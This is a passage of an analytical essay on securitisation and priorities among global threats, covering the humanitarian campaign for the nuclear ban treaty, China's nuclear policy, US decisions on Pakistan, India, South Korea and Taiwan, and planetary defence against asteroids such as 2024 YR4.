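The next advance came from a humanitarian argument against nuclear weapons. The same 2010 document that acknowledged the campaign for a convention also expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of these weapons. States including Austria, Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland built on this phrase, and their humanitarian initiative grew through three intergovernmental conferences in 2013 and 2014 and two UN working groups (Ritchie 2022, *A contestation of nuclear ontologies*). In October 2016 the General Assembly voted to start negotiations, and the following year 122 states endorsed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

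The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and they take on duties towards people harmed by past use or testing. More than seventy states have joined, none of which has nuclear weapons.

Earlier campaigners had asked people to imagine a war that ended civilisation, whereas those in the initiative described one explosion over one city, with the burns, radiation sickness and wrecked hospitals, and argued that no state had the resources to cope with it. Vuori describes this as a move from humanity to human security, where the referent object is individual people and their safety. Instead of a transformed international system, campaigners now sought the application of existing international law to one more weapon, as earlier treaties had done for landmines and cluster munitions.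 On Vuori's reading, the smaller referent object and the less extraordinary demand achieved more than the threat to civilisation had.

This is a problem for the view that invoking the largest threat is the most persuasive approach, and the order of events supports Vuori. But the audience changed along with the language. The campaign for a convention had addressed meetings where any of the nuclear powers could block agreement. The humanitarian initiative took its case to the General Assembly, where a majority of states without nuclear weapons could vote to proceed. The initiative may well have used more persuasive language, but it also had an easier audience, because those states had no nuclear weapons to give up.

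The older argument, that nuclear war threatens civilisation, also survived. The treaty's preamble refers to "the security of all humanity" and to grave implications for human survival. According to Ritchie, scientists told the initiative's conferences that a war with a hundred Hiroshima-sized weapons would have a catastrophic effect on the global climate. This is still physical-threat universalism, but it starts from a smaller war. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Vuori's, that humanitarian language gave states without nuclear weapons a way to act on their own authority. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so it remains unproven whether this language persuades them any better than the threat to civilisation did.

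### China's opposition to nuclear weapons

Vuori found no trace of the anti-nuclear movement's argument in some seventy years of Chinese statements. This is more surprising because China looks like the nuclear power most likely to adopt the argument, having promised since its first test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

Mao Zedong argued nearly the opposite. In 1946 he called the atom bomb a paper tiger that American reactionaries were using to frighten people. In Moscow in 1957 he said that even if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and the world would become socialist. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought this naive and dangerous. Vuori suggests that Mao had a practical reason for his position, because fear of the bomb would have helped China's enemies. For a long time China had no means of striking back after a nuclear attack, and its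 strategy depended on the morale of a vast population. In the 1960s the Chinese authorities treated warnings that nuclear war would destroy the world as reactionary.

Chinese officials objected to nuclear weapons as instruments of imperialism and, later, of hegemony. In the 1950s the Communist Party ran mass petitions against the bomb and claimed more than 200 million signatures for one of them, many of which were faked. According to a 1955 slogan, the signatories opposed nuclear weapons but were not afraid of them. Protesters outside the party did not argue in global terms either. Students in Xinjiang in the 1980s complained about pollution from nuclear tests in their region, and activists who demonstrated against a North Korean test in 2013 spoke about people's health in north-east China.

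China's official language has since moved closer to that of the other nuclear powers. From 2009 its statements on disarmament included the term "strategic balance" and later "strategic stability", which both imply that nuclear weapons will remain for some time. In 2016 China abstained when the General Assembly voted to negotiate a ban, while the other four NPT nuclear powers voted against it. China then stayed out of the talks, saying that disarmament had to be gradual and that the states with the largest arsenals should go first.

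For Vuori, the null result shows that securitisation is a choice. It also shows that a government can support abolition without treating it as urgent. Waiting for Washington and Moscow to disarm first is reckless if the bomb could end humanity at any moment. But if the bomb is mainly an instrument of domination, a country that fears domination has a reason to keep its own until the others give up theirs. Still, the absence of the claim that the bomb could end humanity cannot explain why China stays armed, since Khrushchev kept his weapons even though he said that nobody would be left after a nuclear war to tell communists from capitalists.

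### Nuclearism and anti-nuclearism

In securitisation theory, the difficulty anti-nuclear campaigners face is a failure to persuade an audience. Ritchie sees two sides with different ideas of what makes people safe. He adopts the term nuclearism, coined by Robert Lifton and Richard Falk, for dependence on nuclear weapons as a solution to security problems. In this view, states are predatory, deterrence prevents war, and giving up the weapons would be reckless. Anti-nuclearism is the view that relying on the weapons is a political choice that states could reverse.

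Ritchie then divides each belief into a dominant version and a version held by those with less power, which he calls "subaltern", making four positions.

| Position | Who mainly holds it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic nuclearism | The five NPT nuclear-weapon states and their Western allies | Nuclear deterrence is a permanent necessity |
| Subaltern nuclearism | India, Pakistan and North Korea | The nuclear order is unequal, and acquiring the bomb is a way to resist it |
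| Hegemonic anti-nuclearism | Mainly Western think-tanks, funders and officials | Disarmament is desirable but slow, and new owners are the main danger |
| Subaltern anti-nuclearism | Most supporters of the prohibition treaty | All nuclear weapons are illegitimate, and disarmament is urgent |

The scheme helps place India, which shares the campaigners' complaint about inequality but draws the opposite conclusion. It also connects the prohibition treaty to grievances missing from the language of survival. Ritchie coded diplomatic statements and campaign papers from 2010 onwards and found that supporters of the ban spoke about violence to human bodies, environmental damage and the unequal effects of radiation on women and girls. They also spoke about colonialism, because nuclear powers had tested many of their weapons on other people's land, as France did in Algeria and Polynesia and the United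 Kingdom did in Australia.

Ritchie sees the main contest as one between hegemonic nuclearism and subaltern anti-nuclearism, and thinks it will not end in agreement. He calls it agonistic, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's term for a struggle between adversaries who accept each other's right to take part in politics but whose views cannot be reconciled. Several governments and think-tanks have tried to bring supporters and opponents of the ban closer together. Ritchie thinks these efforts achieve little because they treat a conflict of beliefs as a misunderstanding.

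He took part in the humanitarian initiative and worked with a UN research institute that supported it, so he writes from one side of the dispute. He explains convincingly why the dispute lasts. The nuclear powers already securitise the bomb in their own way, with the nation as referent object and the bomb as its protection. Warnings about the bomb's destructiveness can even strengthen their case, since deterrence depends on that destructiveness. But "irreconcilable" seems too strong. Every member of the NPT accepted the sentence about catastrophic humanitarian consequences in 2010, and China changed the terms of its policy within a generation. Governments move between these positions, though recently few nuclear-armed ones have moved towards abolition.

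### Both agendas in late 2026

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and normally try to agree on a final document. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that after four weeks the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, judged that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to a decision. An important obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats at the meeting, the United States insisted on it. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international inspection.

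A dispute about proliferation thus prevented agreement at the main conference on non-proliferation. The dispute also showed how high non-proliferation can rank for a powerful government. Two nuclear-armed states had attacked facilities in Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, and one of them then made Iran its stated priority at the conference. No state has ever taken comparable action to make an established nuclear power disarm. Iran and its supporters saw the attacks as evidence that the rules apply only to weak states.

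Observers disagree about how serious the failure was. Viet called it "disastrous for this regime", while the Russian foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue had also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022, and argues that these conferences should stop focusing on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them. That might help members agree on the next document, but Viet reported difficulties with more than one section of the draft, and six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty remains in force without a final document, and its members continued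 to express general support for it, but they have become less able to agree on what it requires next.

Disarmament by the two largest nuclear powers has gone backwards. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, though Vuori notes that it covered only weapons on active duty, not those in storage. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, ending the last treaty limits on the two countries' strategic arsenals. The agreements on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles had already ended. These limits also mattered to non-proliferation, because states that have given up the bomb regularly cite them when they ask whether the nuclear powers are keeping their side of the NPT bargain.

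The prohibition treaty's first review conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the opening session that nuclear risks were rising and urged the remaining states to ratify, as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports. Campaigners kept to the humanitarian case. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist speaking for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), began her statement with what medicine does when there is no cure (IPPNW, 2026). Governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating an international trust fund to pay for that help, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

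Unlike the NPT's members, these states adopted a final declaration, though their task was easier because every state with a vote had already renounced nuclear weapons. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, a Japanese campaigner's newsletter, reports that the declaration expresses alarm at a growing reliance on nuclear weapons in military policy and at talk that makes their spread seem normal. Kawasaki sees an example in Japan. The United States is developing a new nuclear-armed cruise missile, and some in Japan, expecting its deployment in East Asia, want to revise the country's long-standing principles against possessing, making or admitting nuclear weapons so that American ones could enter. This would not create a new nuclear-armed state, but it would be a severe defeat for the anti-nuclear movement in the only country that has suffered a nuclear attack.

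## When has non-proliferation been set aside for a more urgent priority?

The United States has set non-proliferation aside both to fight a war and to win a partner. In the 1980s it gave billions of dollars to Pakistan, which was building a bomb, because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 2008 it persuaded the other nuclear exporters to exempt India from one of their main rules, although no war or emergency required it. But in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, two governments it had promised to defend, to give up the technology for a bomb.

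A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, usually produced in centrifuges, or plutonium, extracted from used reactor fuel by reprocessing. Enrichment and reprocessing plants also have civil uses, so a government can build one and deny that it wants a weapon.

### Pakistan, 1979 to 1990

Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after India defeated his country in 1971. France agreed to sell him a reprocessing plant but withdrew in 1978. That year British customs officers noticed suspicious purchases, which led to the discovery that Pakistan was also buying parts for an enrichment plant. The plant relied on centrifuge plans that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen in the Netherlands. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified American records, documents how President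 Jimmy Carter's officials responded.

The Symington amendment, a US law, barred aid to countries outside the NPT that acquired enrichment technology without international inspections. In January 1979 a committee of senior officials decided not to apply it to Pakistan because of the country's "critical importance". Communists had seized power in neighbouring Afghanistan the previous April, and the Shah was losing control of Iran. But in March Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, refused to stop its enrichment programme, and the State Department's legal adviser found the evidence of enrichment too convincing to ignore. On 6 April the United States announced that it had suspended aid.

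Carter's officials decided to do no more than the law required. Gerard Smith, his special ambassador for non-proliferation, wanted to mobilise world opinion against a programme he called "the sharpest challenge to the international structure since 1945". Three days after the announcement, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State* (1979) attacked the government's policy as a "straddle" that tried to keep proliferation separate from Pakistan's security. Even in April 1979, non-proliferation did not rank clearly first within the administration, but Congress had written it into a law that the president could not yet get round.

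Officials were also losing hope that pressure would work. In March an interagency group had rated the chances of stopping the programme as poor. By June the State Department believed it had "reached a dead end", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. It no longer expected to reverse the enrichment programme and hoped instead to prevent a nuclear test. In November Smith toured Western Europe and found little enthusiasm for a tougher line. British and German officials mentioned that China's premier had advised against one, because Pakistan was important to the region's anti-Soviet front.

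After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote to him that the United States would have to give Pakistan more guarantees and arms. He added, in a passage Dawn quotes from a history of the CIA, that it must, "alas", decide that "our security policy toward Pakistan cannot be dictated by our non-proliferation policy". In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brzezinski told the secretary of state that Carter had decided, after meetings on 27 and 28 December, to reaffirm the nuclear policy but urge the Pakistanis to put the problem aside until later. In January 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside "for the time being".

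Carter approved trying to exempt Pakistan from the Symington amendment, but wrote in the margin that he would still prefer some mention of a non-proliferation assurance. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on these decisions describes a proposal for $400 million over two years, half of it military. Carter refused to include F-16 fighters. Zia dismissed the offer as "peanuts" and asked for a guarantee against attack by India as well.

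Ronald Reagan, who took office in 1981, offered much more. Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option*, citing US papers, reports that the two governments agreed on $3.2 billion over six years. The United States also sold Pakistan the F-16s. Congress waived the Symington amendment for five years but required aid to stop if Pakistan tested a weapon. The State Department reasoned that Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb if it had good American weapons and a close friendship with the United States, although the department's own intelligence analysts had written that March that Pakistan "will not give up this program".

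In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with evidence that Pakistani agents were ordering parts for nuclear weapons abroad. Zia denied it. Walters concluded that Zia either did not know what his agents were doing or was the "most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met". By November the secretary of state, George Shultz, had written to Reagan of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances". Reagan responded by telling Zia that Pakistan must not assemble or test a device, pass on the technology or reprocess fuel without inspections. In 1984 he added a limit of 5 per cent on uranium enrichment, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Pakistan exceeded that limit, but American aid continued.

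A US government paper reported by Dawn described the choice as officials saw it. If they accepted Pakistan's nuclear programme, Congress would almost certainly act against the aid, India might bomb Pakistan's nuclear plants, and other countries would stop taking American non-proliferation policy seriously. If they ended the security relationship, they would endanger the Afghan resistance, and Pakistan would have nothing more to lose by building or even testing a weapon. This second risk matters to how the priorities ranked, because it gave officials a non-proliferation reason for continuing the aid as well as a Cold War one.

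Congress wanted firmer proof, and in 1985 Senator John Glenn proposed that the president should have to certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House backed a weaker text, the Pressler amendment, which Reagan signed that August. It required him to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. *The correct narrative on Pressler*, an article later published in *Dawn*, contends that Pakistan knew of the amendment beforehand and accepted it on the understanding that the president would keep certifying for as long as the aid package lasted. Whether or not anyone gave that promise, the amendment began as a way to continue the aid.

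The choice became harder to avoid in July 1987, when US customs officers arrested Arshed Pervez, who was trying to buy a special steel for Pakistan's centrifuges. Another law, the Solarz amendment, required the president to stop aid to any government whose agents illegally sought American goods for a nuclear weapons programme. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) covers the debate that followed. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, wanted to cut aid and offer to restore it only if Pakistan stopped the illegal purchases and verifiably kept to the 5 per cent limit. The State Department feared "weakening the President's hand in discussions with the Soviets on Afghanistan".

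On 17 December 1987, a jury convicted Pervez. The same day, Reagan certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and argued that aid was the best way to dissuade it from acquiring one. In January 1988 he invoked the Solarz amendment and immediately waived it. MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) reports that aid stopped for six weeks that winter, then resumed with $480 million for 1988. A further $4 billion package was to run until 1993. Only Israel and Egypt received more American aid.

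The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush could not certify, as the law required, that Pakistan possessed no nuclear device, and the United States suspended aid and arms sales to the country (Congressional Research Service, 2001). Non-proliferation seems to have regained its rank once the United States no longer needed Pakistan for the war, although twenty months passed between the withdrawal and the cut-off. As late as March 1990, *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1990) waived for another year the ban on aid to countries with enrichment programmes, calling the aid to Pakistan a matter of national interest. Pakistan's programme had also advanced, which made the claim that it had no device harder to defend, and the end of the war probably removed the reason for defending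 that claim.

### India and the nuclear exporters, 2005 to 2008

After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set rules for their sales. From 1992 the group required customers outside the five recognised nuclear powers to accept "full-scope safeguards", meaning international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India refused, and it tested weapons again in 1998. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they would seek full civil nuclear trade anyway. Congress changed American law in 2006, but other countries could not sell to India until the group, which decides by consensus, agreed.

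Washington wanted contracts for American companies and a strong partner in Asia, where China's power was growing. India wanted uranium, foreign reactors and an end to its exclusion from nuclear trade. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, also said that the decision would help India's economy grow in an environmentally sustainable way. None of these aims rested on a claim that survival was at stake. States set the rule aside for ordinary diplomatic and commercial reasons, so non-proliferation can lose priority even without a rival macrosecuritisation.

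In return, India agreed to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspectors. According to the *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008), it also undertook to bring its export controls into line with the group's, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end production of material for bombs. The inspections were a real concession, but the halt to tests was already ten years old and India's military plants stayed closed to inspectors.

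Several governments were uneasy. Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008) reports that New Zealand's disarmament minister called the first round of talks in August 2008 "robust and constructive". The September meeting ran a day longer than planned before the group adopted the statement by consensus. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom accused the United States of putting "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed the deal. If that is true, the consensus is poor evidence that all 45 members had changed their priorities.

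WILPF went too far in also maintaining that the exemption violated the NPT. The treaty itself requires inspection only of what a member exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The requirement to inspect everything the customer owns came from the suppliers' guidelines and from a political commitment that NPT members made in 1995. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Japanese Groups Protest NSG Exemption for India* makes an objection that is harder to answer, which is that India had developed nuclear weapons outside the treaty and would now receive the trade that other countries had obtained by renouncing them.

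Indian ministers defended the exemption as a reward for good conduct. Singh spoke of his country's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". In *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, Mukherjee (2008) recalled that India had long supported the elimination of all nuclear weapons, provided that the same rules applied to everyone. *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008) reports that leaders in Washington, Paris, London and Moscow also welcomed the decision. Three of those four governments hoped to sell India reactors. A less self-interested defence is that refusing nuclear trade with India for three decades had not made it disarm, whereas the agreement at least put more of its plants under inspection.

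Later events support neither side completely. In 2011 the suppliers barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT, so the group evidently still distinguished between treaty members and outsiders. The Hindu reported that India's foreign minister complained in parliament that India's partners must honour the 2008 bargain. But China agreed to build more reactors for Pakistan, another outsider, and justified the sale by citing an older contract. The American exception for a friendly country made it harder to object when China helped a friend of its own. No country left the NPT over the exemption. If critics are right, the damage is that later governments see less value in renouncing nuclear weapons, which is difficult to observe.

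### South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s

In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior South Korean defence planners wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted that American protection would last (National Security Archive, *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I*, 2017). President Park Chung-hee authorised a weapons programme later that year, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. His government was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant.

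American officials worried about pushing South Korea too hard. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, some of them acknowledged the fear of "undue pressure on an already uncertain ally" but argued that settling the nuclear question would protect the alliance as well as the region. Another document from the archive advised persevering because there was "an element of bluff" in Seoul's refusal.

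Canada helped by warning that it could not sell South Korea reactors if the French plant went ahead. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) recounts that in December 1975 the South Koreans asked what nuclear assistance they would get for cancelling the plant. The following month they ended the talks with France, and in December 1976 Park suspended the weapons programme, although some activity continued.

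Taiwan's nuclear programme took longer to end. The CIA concluded in 1974 that Taipei was running the small programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind". In September 1976 Chiang Ching-kuo, then premier, promised that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel. The next year international inspectors found signs of suspicious work with used fuel, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein In Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). The United States secretly confronted the government in 1976, 1977 and 1978, but even these high-level approaches had incomplete results, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). The Taipei Times (1999) reports that the programme ended more than ten years after Chiang's promise, following the defection of Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a CIA recruit.

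In both places, Washington put non-proliferation ahead of avoiding quarrels with allies, but it did not have to choose between non-proliferation and the alliances themselves. Both governments depended on American protection and had no other protector to turn to, so Washington could press them. It was also moving towards diplomatic relations with Beijing, which it established in 1979 while ending those with Taipei, so a quarrel with Taiwan mattered less to it than it once would have. A Taiwanese bomb would have endangered the opening to China, so in this case Cold War strategy and non-proliferation supported much the same policy.

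### Was it a change of rank?

Brzezinski's "alas" is the best evidence that the invasion changed the order of priorities, because it shows he accepted that the United States was giving up something it valued in order to oppose the Soviet Union. He did not argue that the Pakistani bomb was harmless or that the intelligence was wrong. Carter had suspended aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme nine months earlier.

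Yet Carter's officials had decided in June 1979, six months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, that they could not reverse Pakistan's enrichment programme. They were already considering whether to lift sanctions in exchange for a promise not to test. Part of the US retreat on non-proliferation might therefore have happened without the war, though it is hard to imagine Congress approving $3.2 billion in aid and a fleet of F-16s for that promise alone.

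No one tested the belief that pressure would fail while the war lasted. Adelman thought in 1986 that Zia might give up enrichment if he had to choose between it and American aid, but Reagan never made him choose. According to a British record, *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), Pakistani officials told an American envoy after the aid cut-off that they had met American conditions on producing highly enriched uranium and converting it into metal. They said domestic politics prevented them from destroying the bomb cores they already had. If that was true, losing the aid changed Pakistan's conduct, but too late to remove the weapons. Earlier pressure might have achieved more, or it might have driven Pakistan to test a bomb.

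Pakistan also gained bargaining power in 1979, because the United States needed a route into Afghanistan for its weapons and Pakistan controlled the best one. When Representative Stephen Solarz visited Islamabad in 1986, Australian and British diplomats suggested that Pakistan would seek an accommodation over Afghanistan if American aid ended. Park had no comparable threat to make. A government may value non-proliferation as much as before and still win fewer concessions on it from a partner that can withdraw its cooperation. Pakistan did not test a weapon until 1998, so the aid may have encouraged some restraint, although fear of India's reaction could also explain the delay.

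Senior American officials did not believe Zia's false denials, but they needed them because an honest answer would have made it impossible to certify that Pakistan had no bomb. In *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, Burr (2015) presents an arms control official's suspicion that the State Department had influenced the outcome of a Pakistani smuggler's trial to avoid harming relations. This concealment suggests that the United States had no single order of priorities. The White House put the war first, many in Congress put non-proliferation first, and the annual certifications let both policies continue until 1990.

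Even at the height of the war, the administration dropped only the non-proliferation measures that threatened the alliance. American diplomats continued to ask other countries to block sales of sensitive equipment to Pakistan, a campaign that did not hurt the Afghan resistance.

Historians know these disputes well because officials documented them and Washington later declassified much of the record, but cases selected this way are a poor sample. The Wilson Center's collection mentions Israel since 1969 as another case in which other interests overrode non-proliferation, and there may be many more in which officials gave way before anyone wrote a memorandum. Four decisions by one government cannot establish how often non-proliferation is set aside. In all four, it competed with the interests of a state or an alliance, not with a danger to humanity as a whole.

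## Where would defence against asteroids rank?

Planetary defence, the effort to find asteroids and stop them from hitting the Earth, can plausibly claim to protect humanity, because a large enough asteroid would endanger people in every country. It may need nuclear explosives, so Dufek expects the anti-nuclear movement to be its rival for first place. So far, governments have mostly left asteroids to their space agencies, even in February 2025, when astronomers put the chance of an impact in 2032 at 3 per cent.

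### Dufek's argument

In 2019, Dufek responded to scholars who hoped that a loose network of states and international bodies could defend the planet democratically. He asked what would follow if the world had to put defence against asteroids first, without recommending that it do so.

To defend the planet against asteroids, states would have to develop sensitive technology together, control it and agree to use it in an emergency. Dufek thinks they could manage this only if planetary defence took priority over lesser issues, which ordinary politics cannot guarantee. As long as asteroids are one more topic of public debate, he sees no clear reason why they should come before eradicating world poverty. Somebody would therefore have to securitise the threat on behalf of the whole planet and across many fields of policy.

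But people already make claims on that scale for other causes. Many supporters of planetary defence want nuclear explosives to become an acceptable tool, which puts them at odds with the anti-nuclear movement, one of the oldest of these causes. Dufek suggests that this movement, combined with fears for the non-proliferation regime, may equal planetary defence in level, degree "and perhaps acceptance as well". Level and acceptance are two of Buzan and Wæver's three dimensions, and "degree" seems to mean the third, comprehensiveness. Supporters of planetary defence would probably also disagree about which version to adopt. Dufek concludes that someone would need the authority to settle these disputes, and that whoever had it would resemble a global sovereign.

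The weakest step in Dufek's argument is from treating planetary defence as a priority to macrosecuritising it. Searching the sky for asteroids takes decades of modest spending, and the US Congress ordered NASA to do it through ordinary legislation, without anyone declaring an emergency. Only the other part of planetary defence, stopping an asteroid that is on its way, might have to take precedence over other policies. Dufek's argument is much stronger for that case, which may not arise for centuries. His comparison with the anti-nuclear movement is also conjecture, as he acknowledges by writing "may" and "perhaps".

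### How large is the danger?

Small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than large ones. In 2013 a 19-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and sent more than a thousand people to hospital, most of them cut by window glass (Byers and Boley, *Planetary Defence*, 2023). In 1908 an object probably 50 to 70 metres across flattened more than 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest. The asteroid that killed off most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres wide.

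The table combines their estimates of how often impacts occur with NASA figures for how many asteroids astronomers have found and how many they think remain undiscovered.

| Diameter | Likely damage | Average interval between impacts | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 metres | Injuries and broken windows | A few decades | Very small |
| Over 140 metres | Devastation of a region | 30,000 years | About 45 per cent (11,373 found, some 14,000 left) |
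| Over 1 kilometre | Global | 500,000 years | About 95 per cent (874 found, some 50 left) |

These intervals imply that the chance of an impact by an object over a kilometre wide is about one in 5,000 per century. Searches have greatly lowered that estimate, because none of the large asteroids tracked so far is known to be heading for the Earth in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the twentieth that have not been found, which puts the chance at roughly one in 100,000. For objects over 140 metres, the same reasoning gives about one in 540.

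Nobody can calculate the chance of nuclear war in this way, because there is no long record of nuclear wars to average. The evidence for the asteroid threat is therefore unusually good, but it shows that the threat is small. Byers and Boley think political leaders give the subject low priority because a major impact within a lifetime is unlikely. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) says the agency has made progress since 2014 in finding asteroids and flying missions, but with "limited funding and resources". In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, told a scientific meeting that the agency had located only about 40 per cent of the objects over 140 metres. The Washington Times (2026) added that humanity currently had no way to deflect them, meaning that no spacecraft was ready to try.

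### When would deflection need a nuclear explosive?

The simplest way to deflect an asteroid is to hit it with a spacecraft, known as a kinetic impactor. NASA tried this in September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid, at about 22,500 kilometres an hour. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. It was the first time anyone had measurably changed the motion of a natural object in space. Other countries helped, and *Planetary defense with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission and prospects* credits observatories in Chile and South Africa with critical measurements.

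Byers and Boley explain why a small push can be enough. The push works best along the asteroid's path, forwards or backwards, because this changes how long each orbit takes. After several years the asteroid reaches the crossing point early or late, when the Earth is somewhere else.

If a five-tonne spacecraft hit a 140-metre asteroid of nearly three million tonnes at 10 kilometres a second, it would change the asteroid's speed by about 1.7 centimetres a second, which adds up to some 5,500 kilometres over ten years. An asteroid aimed at the centre of the Earth has to shift by at least the planet's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, so one spacecraft would fall just short and two would probably be enough. This rough estimate leaves out the recoil from flying debris and the gradual build-up of the change in timing, which would both increase the shift, and the spacecraft's own travel time, which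 would reduce it. Simulations in *Assembled Kinetic Impactor for Deflecting Asteroids* (2020), based on China's Long March 5 rocket, also produced shifts close to one Earth radius. An ordinary impactor moved a 140-metre asteroid by less than that within ten years, and one that stayed attached to the rocket's spent final stage moved it by more.

According to *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016), the distance gained grows in proportion to the time left and falls with the cube of the asteroid's diameter. If astronomers found the same asteroid one year before impact instead of ten, the push would move it a tenth as far. If they had ten years but the asteroid were 490 metres wide, like Bennu, it would weigh 43 times as much, so the push would move it a forty-third as far. Either case would take a fleet of impactors.

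A nuclear explosive device (NED) could make up the shortfall. The usual plan is to detonate it a short distance above the surface, where its radiation vaporises a thin layer of rock. The vapour flies off and pushes the asteroid the other way. *Internet of Spacecraft for Multi-planetary Defense and Prosperity* (2022) rates this as 10 to 100 times more effective than the non-nuclear alternatives, a range that covers both the tenfold and the forty-three-fold shortfall. *Enhanced Kinetic Impactor for Deflecting Large Potentially Hazardous Asteroids* (2019) calls a nuclear explosion the only feasible option when warning is short or the asteroid is very heavy, though the paper itself proposes capturing a small space rock to use as a heavier impactor.

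The need for nuclear explosives therefore depends heavily on how early astronomers find the asteroid. A telescope that adds nine years of warning can allow two ordinary spacecraft to deal with an asteroid that would otherwise require a nuclear explosive. Anti-nuclear campaigners have good reason to support such telescopes, so the two agendas do not compete over early detection. They conflict mainly over mid-sized asteroids discovered late and the few large ones that nobody has found yet.

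### The case of asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected a new asteroid, 2024 YR4. A month later astronomers could not rule out that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032, which set off procedures that two international groups had prepared for such a case. *About the International Asteroid Warning Network* (Koschny, Fast and Kofler, 2024) introduces both groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network connects observatories and issues alerts, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, made up mostly of space agencies, considers how to respond.

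The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a public warning when an object over 10 metres wide has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Its *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), dated 29 January, put the probability of impact at 1.3 per cent and the asteroid's width at 40 to 90 metres. Blast damage might reach 50 kilometres from the point of impact. The possible impact points lay along a corridor from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia.

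The probability then rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell to 0.004 per cent five days later, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025). This pattern is normal even for an asteroid that is going to miss. Early observations give a wide range of possible paths, and the Earth covers a small part of it. As the range narrows, the Earth covers a larger share and the probability climbs, until the Earth falls outside the range altogether. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) calls 2024 YR4 the most significant impact threat in almost two decades. It reached level 3 on the ten-point Torino scale of impact hazard. Only Apophis, a larger asteroid discovered in 2004, has scored higher.

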